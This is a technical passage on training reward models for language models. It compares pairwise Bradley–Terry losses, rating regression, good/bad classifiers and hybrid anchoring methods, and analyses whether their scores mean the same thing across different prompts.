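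If one pair of responses is rated 4 and 3 and another is rated 1 and 0, the within-prompt term has the same target for both pairs, because the gap is one point in each. Only the mean term reflects that the first two responses are good and the last two are poor. If both poor responses ignore the document that the user supplied, the model can learn that ignoring documents is bad from their mean rating, but not from the comparison between them.

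Omitting the mean term discards about half of the variation in HelpSteer2's ratings. Based on the variances from the section on collecting ratings, the variance of a pair's mean is σ²_between + σ²_within/2 = 0.03 + 0.79 = 0.82, out of a total of 1.61. For the mean of four HelpSteer responses, it is 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42 out of 0.96, or 44 percent. The correct-means model may therefore select better partly because it learned more about what makes a response good, not only because it learned which prompts get good responses.

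A further test supports this reading. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve additional responses and subtracted the model's average score for them from the scores of the responses under test. This removes the model's general level for the prompt. If correct means helped only by improving that level, their lead should have disappeared. The lead over the retrained omitted-means models was 0.042 before the subtraction and 0.060 after. The lead over the permuted-means models fell from 0.103 to 0.030, with an interval that includes zero.

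The comparison with omitted means therefore gives little evidence of better prompt offsets on HelpSteer2. The comparison with permuted means is consistent with a simpler explanation, that forcing all prompts to the same average destroys useful information about level and the subtraction removes it from the other model too. All three kinds of model made worse selections after the subtraction. The average fell by 0.159 points even for the model whose loss had left the offsets free, so that model's general level on a prompt was informative without a mean term.

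### Regression and Bradley–Terry across 40 base models

Even a developer who doesn't need comparable scores may want to know whether regression ranks responses to one prompt as well as pairwise training does. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters both ways. They used HelpSteer2's ratings for regression and the preferences between the same responses for Bradley–Terry training. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50 percent.

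Regression scored higher than Bradley–Terry for 37 of the 40 models, often by a wide margin. Gemma-2-9B reached 88.1 percent with regression and 72.3 with Bradley–Terry, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 83.2 and 68.7. The three exceptions were Phi-3-small and the smallest Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 models.

Ahrabian and colleagues found the Bradley–Terry runs unstable and prone to overfitting. One 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for example, reached only 54.5 percent, barely better than guessing, compared with 78.9 percent with regression. A gap that large looks like failed training rather than a limit of the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski searched for training settings, and their best Bradley–Terry configuration at 0.6 billion parameters reached 74.4 percent on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, so the loss can work with small models and this data.

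The regression models also had two advantages. They made two passes over the data instead of one, and Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights for combining the five attributes by how accurately they predicted held-out preferences.

The paper suggests that the gap between regression and Bradley–Terry narrows for stronger base models, which would agree with earlier reports of similar results from the two methods at around 70 billion parameters. However, its figures contradict this about as often as they support it. Falcon3-10B, one of the best models with regression at 85.9 percent, reached 57.7 percent with Bradley–Terry, while several of the weakest models had gaps of under five points. The safest reading is that ratings make it easier to train a small reward model on about 10,000 prompts.

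## Training on good/bad labels

A good/bad label is an absolute rating with only two levels. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prefer two levels to five because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and because it is easier to tell a concise response from a rambling one than from a very concise one. A two-level scale has only one step, so it doesn't require the assumption that steps are equal. Raters can still differ in severity, with some setting a higher threshold for "good" than others.

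### The score as log-odds

A reward model that learns from such labels is a binary classifier. The network and its linear head are the same as before, but the logistic function now turns the score s of a single response into the probability that its label is "good", p = σ(s). With y = 1 for a good response and y = 0 for a bad one, the loss is the cross-entropy

L = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p).

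Solving p = σ(s) for the score gives s = log( p / (1 − p) ), the log-odds of "good". A score of 0 means a 50 percent probability of "good", a score of 2 means 88 percent and a score of −2 means 12 percent.

The Bradley–Terry loss applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores, so a prompt offset cancels. Training on good/bad labels applies the function to each score separately, so the offset affects the loss. For example, if the complete proof about primes scores 1 and the proof with a fatal gap scores −1, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13 and the cross-entropy, summed over the two responses, is 0.63. Adding 4 points to both scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but raises the cross-entropy to 3.06. Nearly all of that total comes from the broken proof, because its new score of 3 corresponds to a 95 percent predicted probability of being good.

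The slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − y. A prompt's offset therefore minimizes the loss when p − y sums to zero over its responses, which means that their average predicted probability equals the fraction labelled good. This condition determines the offset, as the squared error of the mean did in regression. If every response to a prompt is labelled good, no finite offset satisfies the condition and the loss keeps falling as the scores rise, although the parameters shared across prompts normally limit how far they rise.

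### How the share of good examples moves the zero

The zero of a classifier depends on how many good examples were in its training data. Bayes' rule gives

odds of "good" = (share of good examples / share of bad examples) × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more common such a response is among good examples than among bad ones. Suppose a response has features three times as common among good examples. Its score depends on the training mix as follows.

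| Good examples in training | Odds of "good" | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 43% | −0.29 |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 12 | 92% | 2.48 |

A system that accepts every response scoring above zero would reject this one after the first kind of training and accept it after the other two. Subtracting the log-odds of the share of good responses in training, then adding the log-odds of the share expected in use, corrects the score. For a model trained on a balanced set and used where 80 percent of responses are good, the correction subtracts 0 and adds log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which turns 1.10 into 2.48. Weighting the examples during training has the same effect. Both methods require an estimate of the share in use, which can come from labeling a random sample. Both also assume that good responses and bad responses are each distributed as they were in training, and that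 only their proportions have changed.

In the RLBFF data, 64.6 percent of the labels are positive, which shifts the zero by 0.60. Wang and colleagues describe this as roughly a constant offset. The offset does no harm in their reinforcement learning, because the algorithm subtracts the average score of the responses to each prompt. They also trained a model on balanced data, discarding positive or negative labels at random until each made up half of the total. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 81.5 percent on RM-Bench and stayed at 76.3 percent on JudgeBench. They conclude that the imbalance matters little. But both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, so neither could detect a shift in the zero, and the small loss may come from discarding half the data.

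A constant that is the same for every prompt also leaves pooled selection unchanged. But pooled selection is distorted when the share of good examples differs between kinds of prompt for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose a team collects its bad examples mainly from coding and its good ones mainly from chat, so that 20 percent of the coding examples and 80 percent of the chat examples are good. Because the network can tell code from chat, it learns to score chat 2.8 points higher. This gap is a prompt offset caused by the team's sampling.

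Changing the model that writes the responses can do the same. If a new model solves 60 percent of hard problems where the old one solved 10 percent, the correct shift for hard problems is 2.6 points. If it solves 95 percent of easy problems, up from 90 percent, the correct shift for those is 0.7. A single constant can't correct both, and correcting each kind of prompt separately requires new labels for each.

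### Answers that a program can check

The label "good" is clearest when it means "correct" and a program can check it. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a well-known early example, a verifier for school mathematics. It learned to predict whether a sampled solution reaches the right final answer, and then picked the solution it rated most likely to be correct from many attempts at a new problem.

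Developers now often skip the learned verifier during training and use the check itself as the reward, a practice called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Wang and colleagues, recent general-purpose open-weight models combine this practice with RLHF. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics problems with a single answer, programming contests, and instructions such as using a certain word a given number of times. A learned verifier is still useful when no reference answer is available.

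A calibrated probability of being correct means the same thing on every prompt. Among responses given a probability of 0.9, nine in ten are correct, whether the prompts are arithmetic or olympiad problems. But the probability combines the difficulty of the prompt with the quality of the response.

Suppose the model that writes the answers solves 95 percent of easy problems and 10 percent of hard ones. An answer to an easy problem, given without any working, has a 95 percent chance of being correct. An answer to a hard problem includes careful working of a kind that is 20 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. The odds that this answer is correct are 20 × 1/9, or about 2.2, which is a probability of 69 percent.

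A filter that keeps the answers most likely to be correct ranks the bare answer higher. This is right for building a set with few errors but wrong for collecting examples of good reasoning, because all the evidence for the bare answer comes from the question.

Scores can be averaged as probabilities or as log-odds. Both put responses in the same order, but they have different units. An improvement from 50 to 70 percent is 0.20 in probability and 0.85 in log-odds, while one from 95 to 99 percent is 0.04 in probability and 1.65 in log-odds. Averaging probabilities estimates the fraction of answers that are correct, whereas averaging log-odds gives heavy weight to a few near-certain cases.

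Checkers also make mistakes, and they make more on some prompts than on others. Wang and colleagues mention programs that reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours", or "90°" when it is "0.5π". If a checker rejects a fifth of the correct answers to questions about time, a correct answer to such a question has only an 80 percent chance of being labeled "good". A classifier that learns this will never give these answers a log-odds score above about 1.4, but it can score answers to whole-number questions higher. On multiple-choice questions, worthless reasoning often earns a "good" label because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

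### Compliance with a stated principle

Most requests have no correct answer to check a response against. Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) judges a response on specific principles, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable, instead of whether it is good overall. The reward model takes the prompt, the response and a principle as input and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its score is log P(Yes) − log P(No), which is the log-odds of "Yes" as long as the two probabilities add up to one.

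Wang and colleagues obtained the labels from written feedback on pairs of responses to 40,821 prompts. Up to three people had written a paragraph about each response. A language model listed the principles that each paragraph touched on, quoted the relevant words, and noted whether the response satisfied each principle. Wang and colleagues dropped quotations that didn't match the feedback and the 13.8 percent of verdicts that were "partially". They then kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million labels to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 labels against the feedback, and their majority verdict agreed with 88.9 percent of them.

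They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on these labels and compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses, and with a classifier trained only on whether a response is helpful.

| Training labels | Principle used in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | none | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no, helpfulness only | one for all | 79.9 | 71.4 |
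| Yes/no, many principles | "accuracy of information" for all | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes/no, many principles | one for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

On JudgeBench, the many-principle model loses its whole lead over the helpfulness classifier when it has to use one principle throughout, so much of the benefit there comes from picking a principle for each category. Some of the picks are unexpected, such as "ethical compliance" for the reasoning questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding a wording that happens to work.

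Wang and colleagues present yes/no answers as a remedy for Bradley–Terry scores that can't be compared across prompts, but they don't test this claim. Their benchmark, PrincipleBench, uses its labels only to form pairs in which one response satisfies a principle and the other does not. They could easily have pooled responses from different prompts to test the claim, because three annotators had agreed on each label.

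A principle narrows what "good" can mean. Whether a response is in the language of the prompt is nearly as clear-cut as whether a sum is right. "Clarity", one of the most common principles in the data, is less clear-cut, because a proof may be clear by a mathematician's standard and very unclear by another.

Annotators wrote about whatever struck them, so a response has a readability label only if an annotator chose to mention its readability. The model therefore learns the probability that people would call a response readable, given that they mentioned readability at all. If people mention the readability of code mainly to complain and the readability of essays mainly to praise, code will get lower scores than equally readable essays.

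The scores of a second RLBFF model, which reasons in writing before it answers, also need care because the software returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely next words. The score is set to −50 if either "Yes" or "No" is missing from that list. A response so clearly good that "No" is missing therefore gets the same score as a very bad one. One such case in a hundred lowers an average by about half a point.

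### A rater's yes or no

The helpfulness classifier in the table learned from labels that mark a whole response as good or bad, like those a thumbs-up button collects. KTO, a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, trains a language model directly on such labels, without a separate reward model or paired responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues note that these labels reflect an unknown mixture of principles. One rater may reject a response for an error and another for its tone, and the mixture can change with the prompt.

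The labels for the helpfulness classifier came from a scale with more than two levels. A response was labeled yes if all three annotators called it perfectly or mostly helpful, and no if all three called it slightly helpful or not helpful. Responses that fell in between or divided the annotators got no label. Leaving them out makes the training data cleaner but changes what the classifier's probability means.

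Suppose that raters unanimously approve 10 out of 100 similar responses, unanimously reject 5, and disagree about the other 85. The classifier trains only on the 15 unanimous cases and learns a 67 percent probability that such a response is good, although only 10 percent of the responses won unanimous approval. Its score is zero where unanimous approvals and unanimous rejections are equally common. That point can differ between kinds of prompt, even for responses of the same average quality, if raters disagree more on one kind than on the other.

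### What users say next

Chatbot users produce far more reactions than annotators produce labels, and they are judging answers to their own questions. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward, the ordinal model from the previous section, on reactions in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They first had a language model classify the user's next message in 10,000 exchanges. About 82 percent of the messages were neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. The researchers then read a sample and found that 86 percent of the neutral messages in it were new requests unrelated to the previous response, which suggests that satisfied users mostly move on without comment.

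Because praise is so rare, Peng and colleagues also counted a message as positive if it built on the response with evident interest. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a message with positive feedback within two turns of it, which they had found plausible in 18 of 20 cases. The relabelling added about 12,310 examples and brought the positive ones to roughly 55,000 of the final 186,000, or three in ten. In the first sample, only one in eighteen clear reactions had been positive. The level of the scores therefore depends heavily on how broadly approval was defined.

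Some of the labels may be an LLM judge's rating of the response rather than a record of someone's reaction to it. The labelling model was instructed to treat an unclear message as neutral by default, but it was also allowed to look at the response itself and label an excellent one positive and a poor one negative.

Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used the labelling model to search the negative examples for justified refusals and corrected about 572 of them, 0.3 percent of the data. They then measured the effect on a 4-billion-parameter model's results on the safety questions in RM-Bench.

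| Training data | Prefers the refusal to a dangerous request | Prefers the helpful answer to a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected refusals | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues stress the improvement in the first column, but the second column shows that the correction also made the model more favourable to refusals in general, including some that it should have marked down. So few labels moved accuracy by 62 points, which suggests that the boundary between good and bad refusals is fragile. "I can't help with that" can be a good or bad response depending on the prompt, and the model has to learn the difference from a handful of examples.

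To build the 948-response comparability test described in the previous section, Peng and colleagues ran 5,000 new exchanges through a two-label version of the same pipeline and discarded negative cases until the classes were about equal. Two of the researchers then read the remaining complaints and removed those that seemed to reflect personal taste instead of a poor response. WildReward's lead on this test is measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a response with a positive reaction scores higher than one with a negative reaction. Guessing would give 0.5.

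The test's labels favour WildReward. The test also depends only on the order of the scores, so a good result doesn't show which score to use as the threshold for an acceptable response.

A deeper problem is that how often users complain about a wrong answer may depend on the prompt. Programmers notice when code doesn't run, but a patient given a wrong answer about a drug may never find out. Suppose 30 percent of responses are wrong in both subjects. Programmers complain about 60 percent of the wrong ones and patients about 10 percent, and both groups express thanks for 5 percent of the right ones. If responses that drew neither complaints nor thanks are dropped, 16 percent of the coding labels are positive and 54 percent of the medical ones. A classifier trained on these labels would learn an offset of 1.8 points in favour of medicine, even though the answers are equally good in both subjects.

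That offset would improve the model's test result, because the test labels have the same bias. If 80 percent of the reactions are negative for one half of the prompts and 20 percent for the other half, a scorer that ignores the response and uses just the prompt's half gets a ROC-AUC of 0.80.

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested WildReward on annotators' ratings instead, it did about as well as the six other reward models. The HelpSteer responses it picked had an average helpfulness of 3.24, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for the others, three of which were trained only on pairs.

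Having many users helps. Peng and colleagues trained models on two datasets of the same size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the dataset with more users consistently gave better results on RM-Bench. This fits the idea that differences in severity average out over many raters, though they can't average out completely here because users choose their own prompts.

### Preferences relabelled as good and bad

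A binary classifier can rank responses by its log-odds, which are a continuous score, though Peng and colleagues dismiss earlier classifiers of user satisfaction on the grounds that it can't. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary preference pairs by labelling each preferred response 1 and each rejected response 0, and ignoring which responses had been paired. They used these classifiers and Bradley–Terry models to pick the best of 500 responses, with another reward model standing in for the human annotators. The classifiers generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

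The resulting labels look just like the good/bad labels in the rest of this section, but they contain no absolute information. Every pair has exactly one 1 and one 0, so the average label is one half on every prompt, whether both responses are excellent or both are useless. What the classifier learns is the probability that a response wins its comparison. If a response has true score r_i and its opponents have scores r_j, that probability is the average of σ(r_i − r_j) over the opponents. Sun and colleagues prove that its log-odds s_i satisfy

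s_i ≥ r_i − log E[ e^(r_j) ],

where E is the average over opponents. They treat the last term as a constant, which is correct if all responses face the same pool of opponents. When opponents always answer the same prompt, however, the term varies from prompt to prompt. It is high where the responses are good, so it subtracts much of the difference in level that an absolute score ought to express.

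The table shows this for two prompts with two responses each. The third column gives each response's chance of beating the other response to the same prompt, and the fourth gives its average chance of beating each of the other three responses.

| Response | True score | Wins within the prompt | Wins against all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 73% | 89% |
| A2 | 2 | 27% | 70% |
| B1 | 0 | 73% | 30% |
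| B2 | −1 | 27% | 11% |

A filter that keeps two responses should keep A1 and A2, but if it uses the within-prompt probabilities, it keeps A1 and B1. Comparisons across prompts restore the correct order. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, they also produced better reward models than the same number of comparisons within prompts, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. This evidence is limited because the stand-in annotator's own scores may not be comparable across prompts, and picking the best response to a single prompt would not reveal that problem.

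Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained on relabelled preferences from HelpSteer2 pairs, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. Both losses are minimized by predicting the probability that the label is 1. Among their 1.7-billion-parameter models, the one trained on relabelled preferences had the lowest between-prompt share on HelpSteer2's validation prompts, averaging 0.13 over five runs. The Bradley–Terry model had 0.54 and the model trained on correct mean ratings had 0.33. A low share would be expected because the relabelled preferences have the same average label on every prompt.

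This result is consistent with the human ratings on those prompts, which have a share of about zero. But the same model's share was 0.65 on HelpSteer, far above the human ratings' 0.26, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version had a share of 0.34 even on HelpSteer2. The labels encourage a flat level but do not guarantee one on other data. The flat level also did not help with selection, where this model did hardly better than Bradley–Terry, as the previous section reported.

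The reverse conversion, from real good/bad labels to pairs, also loses information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six responses to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. All six responses passed on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so half of the prompts yield no pairs and a pairwise loss would have to discard them. A classifier can learn from all of these prompts, because their labels show whether responses to each prompt tend to be good or bad.

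## Combining comparisons with an anchored zero

Comparisons can separate two responses that annotators rate equally, while ratings and good/bad labels show how good a prompt's responses are overall. To get both benefits, several methods add a term to the Bradley–Terry loss or train on one kind of data and then the other. Many of these methods give the scores a definite zero, but that zero may not represent the same quality on every prompt, and some anchors erase real differences between prompts.

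### Correct and incorrect solutions

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built Eurus, a family of models for mathematics, code and logic. Writing r_c and r_r for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss of the Eurus reward model on a pair is

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) − log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the chosen score above zero and the rejected score below it. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the first term unchanged, and the derivative of the other two terms' sum with respect to that constant is σ(r_c) + σ(r_r) − 1. This is zero only when r_c = −r_r, so the loss is smallest when zero lies halfway between the two scores. If the scores are 3 and 1, the two anchoring terms add up to 1.36. Lowering both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, reduces the sum to 0.63.

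The meaning of the midpoint depends on how the developers chose the pairs. Yuan and colleagues used the anchoring terms only for UltraInteract, their own collection of reasoning problems with known answers. In its roughly 460,000 pairs, "chosen" means correct and "rejected" means incorrect. They used only the Bradley–Terry loss for another 343,000 pairs, nearly all from the general preference dataset UltraFeedback. The anchoring terms therefore influence where zero falls on an ordinary chat prompt only through the parameters it shares with the reasoning problems.

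On the reasoning problems, zero does separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, but every problem supplies equal numbers of each. By Bayes' rule, the ideal score is then the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with no term for the problem's difficulty.

The previous section compared a bare answer to an easy problem, 95 percent likely to be correct, with a carefully worked answer to a hard one, 69 percent likely. The Eurus loss reverses their order. The bare answer contains no evidence of whether it is correct, so it scores 0. The careful working is 20 times as common among correct answers as among incorrect ones, so it scores log 20, or 3.0. A score of zero therefore means the same strength of evidence on every problem, but the probability of being correct at that score varies. These scores suit someone collecting examples of good reasoning. Someone who wants few errors should first add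 to each score the problem's log-odds of a correct answer, which is 2.9 for the easy problem and −2.2 for the hard one.

The Bradley–Terry term is compatible with this anchor. If the correct and incorrect solutions to a problem are drawn separately, the best score gap under that term is the difference between the same two log likelihood ratios. However, for the hardest problems, Yuan and colleagues obtained correct solutions by showing the model the answer, so a reward model may learn to recognise solutions written with that hint and not only correct ones.

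They added the anchoring terms after seeing how scores changed when language models were trained with three methods. With direct preference optimization, the scores implied by the language model's own probabilities fell for both chosen and rejected solutions, and its average benchmark result dropped from 46.5 to 44.5. With KTO and NCA, the chosen scores rose, and the average reached 48.8 with KTO and 48.1 with NCA. Three methods are thin evidence for a link between absolute scores and reasoning, but the anchoring terms did help the reward model. It scored 82.4 on RewardBench with the full loss, 78.3 without the anchoring terms and 80.8 without the Bradley–Terry term. Most of the drop from removing the anchoring terms came from reasoning, where accuracy fell from 87.0 to 77.5. These figures measure accuracy within prompts, so they show that correctness labels improve the ordering of solutions,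 but not that the zero holds across problems.

### A separate label for each response

Every Eurus pair has one response on each side of zero, but in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), both responses in a pair could be safe, or both unsafe. Annotators called a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and separately judged which of the two responses was more harmful.

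They trained a cost model C, in which a high score means a harmful response. With C_w for the more harmful response, C_l for the less harmful one, and s equal to +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, the loss is

L = −log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w C_w) − log σ(s_l C_l).

The formula differs from the Eurus loss only in the signs s, which come from the annotators, not from the response's place in the pair. The best offset now makes the predicted probabilities of harm add up to the number of harmful responses. If both responses are safe, the loss falls as both scores go below zero.

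Dai and colleagues interpret the zero as an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe. The probability that a response is more harmful than the imaginary one is σ(C − 0) = σ(C), so each safety label works like one more Bradley–Terry comparison. Every response on every prompt is compared with this imaginary response, which links the prompts in a way that ordinary pairwise data do not. But the imaginary response is equally harmful across prompts only to the extent that annotators draw the border in the same place each time. The fourteen named categories should help them do so, though they cannot settle every case.

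The zero matters in the next stage, where the language model learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Because the cost is averaged over prompts, a very low cost on one prompt can offset a harmful response to another. The constraint therefore depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their signs.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that comparisons outweigh the labels in this loss, because five responses have only five labels but ten possible pairs. It gives examples of safe responses that the cost model classed as unsafe, and it trains on the labels alone. However, the formula of Dai and colleagues includes both responses' labels every time a pair appears, so ten pairs contribute ten comparison terms and twenty label terms.

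Misclassification can instead happen when annotators hardly agree on which responses are more harmful. Suppose four of the five responses are unsafe and one is safe. With so little agreement, the comparisons favour nearly equal scores, and the best offset gives all five, including the safe one, a predicted probability of harm near 80 percent.

### The centering penalty

Developers who have only comparisons can still fix the zero, with a penalty that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Helping or Herding?* Written as a loss to minimise, it is

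L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + η (r_c + r_r)²,

where η is a small positive number. If m is the midpoint of the two scores, the penalty equals 4ηm². The Bradley–Terry term depends only on the gap, so for any positive η the loss on a pair is smallest at m = 0, the same place as in the Eurus loss. When a prompt has many pairs with different midpoints, the best offset makes those midpoints average zero. A score of zero then means "about as good as the typical training response to this prompt". If a weak model wrote the responses to the coding prompts, mediocre code gets a positive score.

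The penalty suits the problem Eisenstein and colleagues designed it for. They combined the scores of five reward models, trained from different random seeds, to make errors in any one of them harder to exploit. Each model can learn a different offset for the same prompt. If one model's offset is ten points below the others', the lowest of the five scores will nearly always be that model's. Centering gives the models a common zero. Any common zero would do, because the ensemble only has to choose among responses to one prompt.

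Taking the mean of the five scores doesn't even require that, since the average of the offsets is another constant. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores. They also point out that models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, need no penalty.

TRL, a widely used training library, offers the penalty as an option that is off by default. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the library's documentation, recommends a coefficient of 0.01. At that setting, the penalty adds 0.04 to the loss for a pair whose scores average one point above or below zero, and 0.36 for a pair averaging three points away. A penalty of 0.36 is large enough to affect training, since the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair with equal scores is 0.69.

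The documentation describes the penalty as a way to give the model's output a mean of zero, which people often do by subtracting the average score. Subtracting one overall average shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons across prompts or pooled selection. But the penalty pushes each prompt's average score toward zero separately, so it can change those comparisons and which responses a filter keeps.

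### Two prompts under five kinds of training

Suppose raters gave the two responses to prompt A a 4 and a 3, and the two responses to prompt B a 1 and a 0. On each prompt, 73 percent of annotators prefer the higher-rated response. If asked whether each response is good, 95 percent of raters would say yes for the response rated 4, 88 percent for the 3, 12 percent for the 1 and 5 percent for the 0. The table shows the scores that minimise each loss if the network can fit every response exactly.

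| Training | A, rated 4 | A, rated 3 | B, rated 1 | B, rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | a + 0.5 | a − 0.5 | b + 0.5 | b − 0.5 |
| Centering penalty | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Eurus terms, "good" = chosen | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Eurus terms, true good/bad labels | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Regression on ratings | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A 73 percent preference corresponds to a gap of one point, so plain Bradley–Terry training fixes the gaps and leaves a and b free. The centering penalty sets both to zero. In the third row, a response with a 73 percent chance of being chosen has log-odds of 1, so the anchoring terms alone are smallest at scores of 1 and −1. The Bradley–Terry term is smallest when the gap is one point, as with 0.5 and −0.5, and the sum of the terms is smallest at about 0.7 and −0.7. In the fourth row, the scores are the log-odds of "good", which happen to have the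 same one-point gap as the comparisons.

A filter that keeps the two highest scores should keep both responses to prompt A, which have an average rating of 3.5. With true labels or regression, it does. The centering penalty and the pair-derived labels give prompts A and B the same scores, so the filter keeps the better response to each, for an average rating of 2.5. Like the relabelled preferences in the previous section, pair-derived labels contain no information about level.

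Plain Bradley–Terry training may well select better than these two. It lets the network set a and b, and the earlier experiments found that the general level of a network's scores often reflects quality. The pair-derived anchors penalise that level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's permuted means also pushed the average score on every prompt toward the same value, and they made selection worse. Those experiments used regression, so a centering penalty could harm selection more or less than it did there, particularly with a small coefficient.

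The true labels determine the zero point more reliably than the distances from it. If every rater called both responses to prompt A good, the responses' scores would depend on when training stopped, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt might be no better than one that scores 3 on another.

### Regression first, comparisons second

*HelpSteer2-Preference* has both ratings and comparisons for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could train on either or on both in turn. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tried three pairwise losses. With g for the score gap r_c − r_r, and m for the strength of the preference (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"), the losses are

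regular: −log σ(g)
margin: −log σ(g − m)
scaled: −m · log σ(g).

The margin loss requires a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss instead counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data. The table gives the results on RewardBench, where regression on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0.

| Pairwise loss | Started from the base model | Started from the regression model |
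|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

With well-matched data, regression and the best pairwise loss are about equally accurate, and only the scaled loss improved on the regression model it started from. The benchmark has 2,985 items, so each result has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the improvement of 0.7 is not large. Wang and colleagues attribute it to complementary information in the ratings and comparisons. They then moved the weights about 50% further in the direction the second stage had changed them, which raised the result to 94.1.

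Ratings anchor the model in the first stage, but all three losses in the second stage depend only on g, so they don't constrain the offset. In the simplified linear case from the first section, some of the anchor survives because pairwise training doesn't change the weights of features that are identical for the two responses. But it does change the other weights, which also affect the general level of the scores. Suppose regression learned to subtract one point for a refusal, and comparisons increase this to three. On a prompt where both responses refuse, both scores fall by another two points. Regression would correct this drop if it didn't match the ratings, but the second stage doesn't use the ratings.

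On the responses in RewardBench, the final model's scores ran from −33.50 to 2.654, although the rating scale runs from 0 to 4. The range alone doesn't show that scores became less comparable across prompts, because stretching all the scores in the same way would preserve their order. RewardBench can't show this either, because it compares responses only within a prompt. A model with a perfect anchor and one with large, arbitrary offsets between prompts could both score 93.7.

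Wang and colleagues recommend regression for filtering data with an absolute threshold, and the slightly more accurate combined model for RLHF. They do not recommend the combined model for comparisons across prompts.

### Ratings and comparisons in one network

Keeping the ratings in the loss throughout training holds the anchor in place, as long as the developer uses the output that the ratings train. The simplest version has one output and adds both losses:

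L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + λ[(r_c − u_c)² + (r_r − u_r)²],

where u_c and u_r are the ratings and λ is a weight. Only the rating terms depend on the offset, and they are smallest when the pair's mean score equals its mean rating. Zero then means a rating of 0 on every prompt, with all the strengths and faults of the ratings. The gap is a compromise, because the two kinds of data use different units. If 95 percent of annotators prefer a response rated 4 to one rated 0, the comparison favours a gap of 2.9 and the ratings favour a gap of 4.

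Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, keep the two outputs apart. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of features f. One linear head, with weights w_S, learns from comparisons, and another, with weights w_M, predicts ratings for several attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The loss is

L = −log σ( w_S · (f_c − f_r) ) + ‖w_M · f − u‖²,

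averaged over a set of pairs for the first term and a set of rated responses for the second. The two sets need not contain the same responses, so a developer can combine many cheap comparisons with a few expensive ratings.

The rating heads have an anchor, but the comparison head does not. Its loss still depends only on a difference, and the ratings influence it only through the shared features. Zhang and colleagues score responses in three ways, and these differ in how well they suit comparisons across prompts:

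- The comparison head alone keeps its prompt offsets.
- The average of the rating heads has the zero of the rating scale.
- The average of the two keeps part of the comparison head's offset.

Even the second option has a problem, because HelpSteer2, the source of the ratings, includes complexity and verbosity among its attributes. An equal-weight average gives higher scores to answers when the prompt calls for long, technical ones, so an answer to a tax question can outscore an equally helpful answer to a question about breakfast. Using only the helpfulness head avoids this.

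Zhang and colleagues prove that the outputs of the two heads, the average predicted rating r_m and the comparison score r_s, satisfy r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε for some constants c and ε. The proof assumes, among other things, that the two kinds of data are positively correlated. A higher comparison score therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the predicted rating. But the theorem also assumes that the features are bounded, which limits both scores, so for any c, a large enough ε makes the inequality true. If ε were 5 on a scale from 0 to 4, for example, the guarantee would be uninformative. The theorem therefore does not establish a common zero for the comparison head.

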